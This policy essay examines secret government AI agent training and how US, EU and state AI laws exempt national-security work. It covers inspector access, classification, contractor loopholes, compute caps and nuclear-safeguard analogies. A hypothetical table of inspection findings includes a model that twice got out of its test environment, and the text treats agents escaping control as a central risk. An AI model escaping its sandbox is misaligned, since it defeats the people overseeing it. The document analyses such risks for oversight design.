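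The non-profit group Protect Democracy has tried to get the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many unclassified government records. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The group sued on 1 September and filed a motion that month asking the court to order faster processing (Protect Democracy 2026). The two sides reached an agreement, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports, from a letter by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, that the office later declined to hand over key documents. An inspector who relied on such a request would have waited months without learning the rules.

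The review may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or his sources. The only clear public example of the government telling a company to withdraw models is the export letter to Anthropic in June. If there were others, the companies complied even though the June order gave no one the power to reject models.

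### How CAISI stopped publishing

Officials can stop a civilian agency from publishing its work without classifying it. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

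Nobody has published a written instruction. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter cites the Journal's story in a footnote, so it is not independent evidence.

It is easier to confirm that the reports stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre no longer published its research and had no permanent leader (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently begun to receive informal reports from the staff.

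Before the halt, CAISI had published work on security flaws in the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and businesses could use that work when choosing a model. Today, a CAISI inspector who found a forbidden training run could tell other officials but might not be able to tell anyone else. She could not challenge the reported instruction under the classification rules, because it was an ordinary management decision.

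Intelligence officials have meanwhile gained influence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the NSA and leads the president's task force on "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reports that he is also temporarily running Cairncross's old office while a nominee awaits Senate confirmation. An inspector who wanted CAISI to publish again would now have to persuade Clayton. CISA, one of the three agencies assigned to build the benchmark under the June order, is not on the task force, as Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

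### The pause in cryptography research

The government has come closest to demanding clearances for AI research over code-breaking. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

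VandeHei was not sure that every lab had complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). They said that Google's research had practically stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption and were restricting customers' ability to look for more, but they did not announce a pause in their own research.

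The same two sources described proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies. Under these proposals, people in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Clearances are common for private employees on secret government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

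It is also unclear which law the NSA would use. Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover discoveries that a lab owns and controls, so a binding clearance rule would probably need a contract, a new statute or an export control. The labs have cooperated so far, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

One source in the Geo News copy warned that some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to read their own work once it was classified. A similar rule for training methods could shut out most auditors and the engineers who invented the methods. No one has reported a proposal to extend the rule to training methods.

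### Should the NSA be the inspector?

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for weaknesses and handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, which already has secure rooms and advanced code-breaking tools. CAISI, a civilian agency, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The labs' private work with the NSA also seems to have benefited the public, since their disclosures led the agency to issue a warning about encryption on 2 December, earlier than the companies had expected.

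There is also a good reason to keep some tests secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. A columnist at Semafor doubts that the government has much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so new.

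The consultant Michelle De Mooy suggests a way to separate reasonable secrecy from unreasonable. She begins by conceding that reviewing powerful models before release makes sense. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, then asks:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
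- What can a developer do about a decision it believes is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

The June order is weak on these questions. It allows up to 30 days for a review but doesn't settle when that period starts or what happens if the government wants longer. It has no appeal procedure, and under its final section nobody can enforce it in court. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models by August, under unpublished criteria.

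Her best argument is that the government could publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves secret. It did the same with encryption for decades, publishing the key length that triggers export controls while keeping its methods of assessing encryption classified. This approach answers most of the worry about helping attackers.

De Mooy warns against using compute as the only criterion, and Lorup's laboratory agent, which was trained with little compute, supports her warning. For a tool-only rule, the government could instead publish a trigger based on tool use and the number of actions in a task, without revealing anything about its tests.

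Giving more people clearances would not by itself produce good oversight. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, explains why in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Even the people who use an AI system may not understand how it reaches its results, and national-security secrecy keeps most outsiders from examining it at all. A legislator or judge with a clearance gets past the secrecy but still has to understand the system, often without expert help.

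The court that oversees American intelligence surveillance had this problem with a much simpler technology. From 2006 it allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The judges had access to classified information and had repeatedly renewed the programme, but they missed the violation for more than two years because they relied on the agency's own description of its system. An inspector who accepts a developer's summary of a reward could make the same mistake.

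Oversight can be weak for reasons other than secrecy. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart put much of the blame on Congress, because voters seldom reward members for studying intelligence agencies and the committees lack expertise. A new right to see training records would achieve little if the people who had it lacked the time to read them.

### Five findings from a secret run

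Suppose a tool-only rule applies to the military, and a contractor is training a model to plan supply routes for the Defense Department. A civilian inspector with the right clearance spends a week at the site and makes five findings.

| Finding | Who could safely learn of it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor rewarded the model for completing tasks of up to 200 actions, which the rule forbids | The public | The verdict gives away little of the method |
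| The model twice got out of its test environment, once without the contractor noticing | The public, in a summary | The exact flaw would help attackers until someone fixes it |
| The simulated ports match those of a particular foreign country | A congressional committee | The country's name points to a military plan |
| A new grading technique halved the training time | Nobody beyond the department, the contractor and the inspector | The verdict does not depend on it |
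| An official classified the logs a day after the inspector asked for them, and told a colleague that this would keep her out | The public | It reveals nothing about the training |

The department has the strongest motive to hide the last finding, even though it is the least sensitive. The official's remark would prove a motive for classification that Executive Order 13526 forbids. Officials rarely leave such clear proof, so an inspectorate should keep a dated record of every request it makes.

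If the department has only one project of this kind, publishing the first finding, that the rule was broken, would reveal that the project exists. The inspectorate could instead wait and include the violation in an annual count of secret runs. It would also need to keep the first and third findings apart, because a foreign government would learn from the two together that the United States is training agents to plan around its ports.

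If the grading technique in the fourth finding made the training agentic, the committee should hear about it too, from an expert who can explain it.

Under the current rules, the Defense Department would make all five decisions. It could put every finding in the most secret category. The inspector could challenge that choice but could not publish the findings in the meantime.

### Ways to readmit civilian inspectors

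Congress could create a civilian inspectorate whose staff have clearances and a legal right to enter. It did so for nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when it established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's cleared inspectors work at the main sites, and it regularly publishes their safety reports. In 2018 the Energy Department, which runs the plants, issued an order that limited the board's access to information and staff. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year. An AI inspectorate would need that right from the start, because an agency could otherwise keep inspectors out by denying that they had a need to know.

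The inspectorate would also need protection from dismissal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small body whose cleared members review counterterrorism programmes, published detailed reports on NSA surveillance in 2014. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to do most of its official work. CAISI would be even easier to silence, because it has no board and its acting director also runs its parent institute. Turning it into an inspectorate would require a larger budget and a law that lets it publish without White House permission.

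Evaluators could also work permanently inside the labs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included this in the legislation he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A resident evaluator would see changes between formal inspections and might notice an undeclared team or cluster of chips. But residents can miss things, as dozens of federal examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase did in 2012, when one trading office lost about $6 billion. Resident evaluators would also be kept out of classified projects unless the law gave them clearances and access. Amodei's proposal does not cover the government's own laboratories, only companies.

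Someone outside the agency also has to know that a secret project exists. Deeks has suggested regulating some national-security AI like covert action, for which the president must approve each operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. If Congress applied these rules to agent training, a few legislators would at least know which projects to ask about. They should be able to bring a technical adviser, because without one they would, like Rockefeller, be unable to fully evaluate what they were told.

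Unclassified summaries are the easiest remedy. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction. The intelligence agencies already publish such figures on their surveillance, so counts like these are possible. Longer summaries are more useful but invite arguments over wording. The Senate intelligence committee finished its report on the CIA's treatment of detainees in December 2012 and spent much of the next two years negotiating over what it could publish. It released a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, while the full report of more than 6,700 pages remained classified. For AI, the inspector should write the summary, and the agency should have until a fixed date to object to specific facts.

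A law could go further and bar agencies from classifying evidence of forbidden agent training. This would replace the existing test of an official's motive with a test of what the information shows, which is much easier to apply. But the best evidence, such as the reward, may also reveal an algorithmic insight. If the law covered the entire reward, agencies would fight every finding, and some would probably stop keeping good records. It would work better if it covered only a few facts: that a violation took place, when it happened, who approved it and whether it has stopped.

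Time limits would help most if they applied to inspectors' access to records. Currently, an agency has 60 days to answer a challenge to classification, and a challenger who gets no reply must wait 120 days before going to the interagency appeals panel. De Mooy wants models to be cleared for release if the government misses its deadline for reviewing them. Automatically publishing a secret training recipe would be far riskier, but a cleared inspector could safely be allowed to read the records after, say, ten working days without a decision.

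Someone who doesn't work for the agency should decide appeals. The interagency panel consists of officials from departments that classify information themselves, including Defense and State. In 1992 Congress created a more independent board for records of President Kennedy's assassination. Its members were five private citizens with clearances, who could order an agency to release a document. Only the president could overrule them on executive branch records, and the president had to give the board an unclassified explanation. A similar board could settle disputes over inspection reports without seeing much of the training recipe, because the disputes would usually be about a few sentences.

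## How governments exempt their own agent programmes

A national-security exemption removes military, intelligence or security activity from the scope of a law. Even an inspector with a clearance and a legal right of entry then has no rule to enforce. An agency that relies on the exemption doesn't have to classify anything or turn inspectors away, because it can answer that the law does not apply to it.

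No country has adopted a tool-only rule, so no government has exempted itself from one. But the main recent AI laws and treaties contain exemptions, and the drafters of a tool-only rule would probably borrow their wording.

### The exemptions on the books

| Law or policy | Operative words | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | None to this clause |
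| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3(2) | "A Party shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests | None |
| The same convention, Article 3(4) | Leaves out all "matters relating to national defence" | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 on federal use of AI | Leaves out AI "being used as a component of a National Security System" | None to the memorandum, but the president replaced the separate policy for those systems |
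| California's SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk" excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government" | Took effect on 1 January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same exclusion | Lawmakers rewrote the act, and the new version has the exclusion |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Closely follows California's definitions | New law |

The EU exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, depends on a system's purpose, so a private contractor gets the same treatment as a defence ministry. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The recital also limits the exemption, since a military system falls under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work.

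The word "exclusively" matters most to an inspector. A company that sells one model to both hospitals and armies cannot claim the exemption for it. If the company trains a copy further for an army alone, it can probably claim the exemption for that copy. The EU's AI Office could then ask how the company trained the original model but not what it did to the copy.

National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out. An agent that tracks terrorist suspects for the police could fall under either. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a narrow view of similar claims. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that a government ordering phone companies to hand over data cannot escape EU privacy law just by citing national security.

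The EU amended the AI Act this year through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The text that negotiators agreed in May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the military exemption in Article 2 unchanged, though it amends two other paragraphs of that article and adds a new one.

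The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) excludes defence entirely and lets countries choose not to apply it to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, which is slightly too strong because that understanding is part of the text. However, the convention creates no international inspectorate to check whether countries honour it.

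Both European texts also exempt most research and development. The convention excludes systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act has a similar clause. Developers do most of their training before anyone uses a model, so a tool-only rule with this clause would do little to restrict even a civilian company.

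### How US law exempts federal and contract work

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director, requires US federal agencies to manage the risks of important AI systems and to list their uses of AI each year. It exempts national security systems from both requirements. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) extends this exemption to any AI used within the intelligence agencies.

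A federal statute defines national security systems to include systems for intelligence, for commanding forces and for weapons, and any other system that an agency protects at all times under the procedures for classified information. An agency can therefore exempt a system by classifying its data. Software for routine military logistics would normally fall outside the definition, but an agent that plans supply routes from classified port surveys would be covered.

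Vought's definition of an agency also leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, including those that do defence research, such as the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The memorandum may still apply when these laboratories build AI on behalf of an agency it covers, so an inspector should ask which agency ordered the work.

Until June 2026, the exempt systems had their own rules. In October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum whose accompanying framework required national security agencies to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact AI. The White House memorandum of June 2026 revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It ordered a new policy for national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. Whether the military must still keep an internal list of its agents now depends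 on that policy. An inspector should ask for the list by name, because it would be the best starting point for any inspection.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does require military AI to be reliable and controllable, but that differs from a tool-only rule, which would forbid an autonomous general agent no matter how well its operators could control it.

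The state laws make developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Their exceptions would matter most to a defence contractor. California's law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Suppose a lab supplies a new frontier model to the Defense Department. California would normally require a public report on the model, since the department is a third party. The lab would be exempt from this requirement if the contract forbade it to disclose that the model exists. It would still have to publish if the contract didn't mention disclosure, because there would be no strict conflict.

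The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a lab redact its report to protect national security, but the lab must describe what it removed and why, as far as the concern permits. AGORA's copy of the bill also requires the lab to keep the full version for five years, so a later inspector could ask for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes similar redactions in New York.

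Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Because Illinois took most of its definitions from California, the auditors probably won't have to examine risks from lawful federal projects.

### What is public about military agents

The Defense Department has been fairly open about wanting AI agents. In March 2025 it hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project to use agents in planning military operations. That July it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop what it called "agentic AI workflows". Its AI strategy of January 2026 included Agent Network, a project for agents that help commanders with tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

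These announcements describe uses and budgets, but not rewards or training environments. They also don't show that anyone trained a new agent, because a contractor can build a military agent by connecting an existing commercial model to tools, the same method used to build Coscientist from GPT-4.

The department has also moved commercial models onto its secret networks. In February 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told company executives that the military wanted advanced models on its classified and unclassified systems. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, which relays a Reuters story, adds that officials wanted fewer restrictions on users. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The agreements,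 which cover the use of models but not their training, left out Anthropic because of a dispute over its safety limits on military use.

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models could already read classified documents to answer questions, but they had not been trained on them. Training would put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model itself. An unnamed defence official said this should make models more accurate at certain tasks.

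The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and the first tests would use unclassified data. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects, on copies of the companies' models. Both outlets were summarising MIT Technology Review's story, so there is only one source, and the Pentagon did not comment on it. The story described discussions and did not show that any company had started training.

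The plan may not involve agents either. None of these reports mentions whether the training would reward single answers or long chains of actions. A model that learns from intelligence reports and then answers analysts' questions is the military equivalent of the chemistry model, and a tool-only rule might well allow it.

Less is public about China's programmes. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an open model from Meta into a military question-answering system called ChatBIT. ChatBIT was also a tool rather than an agent, but it shows that a military can build on a civilian model instead of paying to train its own.

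### How a contractor could get round a tool-only rule

Suppose Congress passes a tool-only rule with an exemption like the one for national security systems, and the Defense Department then hires a lab to train an agent for military planning. The table shows the stages of that project until its results reach the lab's commercial products.

| Step | What would happen | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
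| Contract | The department pays a lab to build a military agent | Has happened, though the public record does not show new agent training |
| Exemption | The department classifies the data, so the project becomes a national security system | The rule exists, but applying it to agent training is conjecture |
| Secret recipe | The department classifies the training method as work done for the government | Legally possible, with no public example |
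| Silence | The lab leaves the run out of its declarations to the inspectorate | Conjecture, although federal inventories already omit national security systems |
| Return | Engineers use the method in a commercial model, or the weights themselves reach one | People do move between the two kinds of work, but reuse of a secret recipe or military weights is conjecture |

A lab could honestly leave an exempt training run out of its report to the inspectorate if the form covers only runs subject to the rule. If the form covered all large runs, including exempt ones, the lab would at least have to enter a date and an amount of computing.

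A similar gap already exists in the government's own review of new models. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* observes that Executive Order 14409 provides for early testing only of models that a company plans to release to others. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that as of early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of the public ones. Among other remedies, it proposes a monthly report on what companies have built, sent to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. A civilian inspectorate would still not learn from this report what companies have built for the government.

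Federal rules on reuse would do little about the last step. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that a companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. But the memorandum exempts AI that agencies buy for national security systems, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Secrecy law would still stop a lab from taking classified data for its own use. The main gap concerns methods, because M-25-22's restrictions on reusing data don't cover what a lab discovers about how to reward an agent.

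Such a discovery would most likely spread through the people who made it. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, part-time reserve officers. The White House memorandum also orders a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside the government to help with national security problems as needed. Under these schemes, some people will know both the military and the commercial methods. There are good reasons for both schemes, and neither is evidence that anyone has reused a secret method.

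Weights seem less likely to return to the lab intact. Vought's memorandum warns agencies that models can reveal details of their training data, so the Pentagon would have a strong motive to keep a model trained on its intelligence reports. A lab could more plausibly train a commercial model on the military agent's harmless outputs, if its contract allowed it.

The inspectorate might also be unable to stop a forbidden agent it found. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects these principles to become contract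 terms. If the inspectorate ordered a contractor to switch off its agent, the contractor might then have neither the right nor the technical means to obey.

A tool-only rule could close much of this loophole without opening the military project to inspection. It could forbid a lab from using a method in any commercial run unless it can show the method to the inspectorate. The lab would then have to either ask the department to release the method or leave it out of its products. Enforcement would still be hard when someone can remember the method as a single sentence, but the lab could no longer use secrecy as an excuse for an incomplete record.

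### What nuclear safeguards exempt and what countries must still declare

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a military exemption since the early 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore had to decide what happens when a country takes uranium out of inspection for use in a submarine.

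Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's model for its agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons, sets out how a country can withdraw nuclear material from inspection. The country must inform the agency and confirm that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into an explosive while inspections are suspended. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on how long the suspension lasts or in what circumstances it applies. Throughout, the country must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its uninspected material. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

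The agency's agreement to the arrangement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The country thus keeps the reactor's design and the submarine's movements secret, but the agency knows that the exempt activity exists and how much uranium is in it.

No country had completed a Paragraph 14 arrangement by 2025. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea, while Brazil and Australia have both opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in 2021 that other countries could cite the Australian plan to remove bomb-grade material from inspection for years. Australia has answered part of this concern by promising not to enrich uranium and arranging to receive its reactors already sealed. Paragraph 14 requires neither precaution, so it shows what inspectors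 can ask for but not that the arrangement works.

The United States has a much broader exemption. As a recognised nuclear power, it does not have to accept inspections, but it voluntarily agreed to an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access and took effect in 2009. The protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The United States decides what fits that description.

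The United States still has to declare a good deal of civilian work, including nuclear research, uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and exports. Its first declaration, which the government printing office put online by mistake in 2009, ran to more than 260 pages on hundreds of civilian sites and programmes. But the protocol does not require a total for the excluded activities, so an inspector cannot tell from the declaration how many locations the United States left out.

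For a tool-only rule, paragraph 14 is clearly the better model. Under it, a government would declare that an exempt programme exists, how much computing it uses and when the exemption ends. It would also promise not to use that computing to train an autonomous general agent. The American wording would let the government leave the programme out of its declaration.

The comparison fails when something returns from military use. Inspectors can weigh and analyse uranium that comes back from a submarine programme, but if a training method or a set of weights comes back, the military still has its copy and the inspectors have no quantity to check against. They would have to inspect the commercial project that receives it.

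### A compute cap on exempt programmes

In AI, the closest equivalent to a quantity of uranium is an amount of computing. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing a year and exempts 30 for national security. A forbidden training run needs 5 units. If inspectors know nothing about how the exempt units are used, the country could hide 30 ÷ 5 = 6 forbidden runs a year.

Suppose the inspectors still can't see what the exempt computers are doing but can measure how much computing they do, and the law caps the exempt total at 4 units a year. One forbidden run needs more than that, so the military couldn't hide one in the exempt pool within a year, and it wouldn't have to reveal its rewards or datasets.

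This result holds only if the meter covers every exempt chip and the military has no secret data centre and cannot borrow computing from the civilian pool or from abroad. An agency must also be unable to split a training run between years. Developers routinely pause training and resume it from a saved copy, so an agency could use 4 units in December and the fifth in January. If the limit applied to any 12-month period instead of each calendar year, the agency could still finish the run, but not until just over a year after starting it.

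A forbidden run must also continue to need 5 units, and it almost certainly won't. If better algorithms reduce that need g-fold each year, a run needs 5/g^t units after t years and fits under the cap of 4 once t = ln(5/4) / ln g. That takes about ten weeks with a threefold yearly gain, and about six and a half with the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. To last a full year, the cap would have to start below 1.67 units at the slower rate or 0.83 at the faster one.

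Finally, the 5 units must cover everything the agent needs. An agency could instead start from a base model that a company trained lawfully in the civilian pool, and use exempt computing only for the agentic reinforcement learning. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that this stage uses half a unit.

| Cost of one forbidden run | Runs that 30 exempt units could hide | Runs that 4 exempt units could hide |
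|---|---|---|
| 5 units, at today's cost | 6 | 0 |
| 1.67 units, after a year of threefold gains | 18 | 2 |
| 0.83 units, after a year of sixfold gains | 36 | 4 |
| 0.5 units, starting from a civilian base model | 60 | 8 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that no computing goes to the military's ordinary work. On these figures, a cap seems useful against large training runs that start from scratch but weak against the smaller runs that turn an existing model into an agent. A drafter could partly make up for this by requiring governments to declare every base model that enters the exempt pool.

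### Why governments want exemptions

The official case for an exemption begins with competition from rivals. The White House memorandum states that America's competitors kept developing autonomous military technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while earlier administrations slowed American adoption with bureaucracy. On this view, applying a tool-only rule to the Pentagon would weaken the United States militarily without restraining its rivals.

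Disclosure also carries military risks. Training environments can point to a war plan, as the simulated ports did, and a record of failed tasks would help an enemy plan around the agent's weaknesses. Even the total amount of computing used might reveal a sudden expansion. These concerns are reasonable, and a government that ignored them would not get a treaty through its legislature.

A government that claims an exemption nobody can check gives its rival the same freedom. If the United States may train any agent it calls military without telling anyone, so may China, and American officials would have to plan for the worst. Both governments could then use a small exempt programme, which neither would have minded, to justify building large ones.

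Something like this happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret one too, although the United States had ended its own in 1969. Soviet leaders may well have cheated anyway, but the lack of inspection made it easy for people like Alibek to think they were only keeping up with the Americans.

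The strength of this reply depends on the law's purpose. The EU AI Act mainly protects people in Europe from harmful products, and it can do most of that without covering the military. A tool-only rule is meant to prevent a kind of system from existing, so an agent that escapes control is just as much of a failure if an army trained it. Governments have also accepted chemical weapons inspectors at military sites. Secrecy is therefore a much better argument for limiting what inspectors see at a military programme than for exempting the programme.

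### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would need an agreement to create an exemption that both could check. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the US government had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. An inspectorate could one day use such a channel to ask about a suspicious training run, but the announcement did not oblige either country to answer.

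Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi included a shared commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats can quote that commitment to either government,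 but they don't yet have a written version of the agreement Bessent described.

Even if both countries signed the agreement Bessent described, it would not restrict how they train agents, because it concerns how militaries use AI. They could have an officer approve every order an autonomous agent proposed and still train such agents in secret without violating the agreement.

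## How nuclear and chemical inspectors worked around secrets

A treaty that restricted how countries train AI agents would need inspectors, but the governments that signed it would want to hide their best methods. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked with this conflict for decades. Their usual solution is managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets but let inspectors answer their question. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012) describes managed access as a way to let people without clearances into sensitive sites. An inspector of a classified training run would need the same kind of access.

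### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge hall

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, uranium-235, separate from the heavier ones. Plants connect thousands of these machines into groups called cascades. Depending on the piping, the same machines can make reactor fuel, with about 4% uranium-235, or bomb material, with about 90%. The centrifuge's design is secret because a country that learned it could build its own plant, but inspectors only have to find out what the plant is making.

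At first, operators kept inspectors out. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, the former IAEA official Demetrius Perricos recalls that the operators of the Dutch plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors in. The inspectors could look around outside, but from there they could not rule out diversion or higher enrichment.

Six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980, after disputes over access had delayed an agreement for more than a decade. They were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the Almelo technology (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel 1984) describes two and a half years of study by the six countries, the IAEA and Euratom. Even the Almelo partners disagreed,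 and by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors, according to government papers used in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017).

In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, the American team of Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) combined instruments, locations and degrees of access into 290 possible arrangements and found 84 of them feasible. The arrangements ranged from inspectors carrying their own radiation detectors through the hall to inspectors waiting outside while plant staff carried a sealed detector around for them. The team doubted that the latter would work, because the inspectors would need a way to confirm from a distance that the staff had held the detector in the right places.

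The project reached its conclusion on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. Inspectors would enter the halls, but only a limited number of times a year and without warning. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the decision on access largely to political compromise, although the project was meant to be a technical forum. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, give the terms as they later worked in practice:

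- Inspectors make 4 to 14 visits a year, on dates the country cannot predict.
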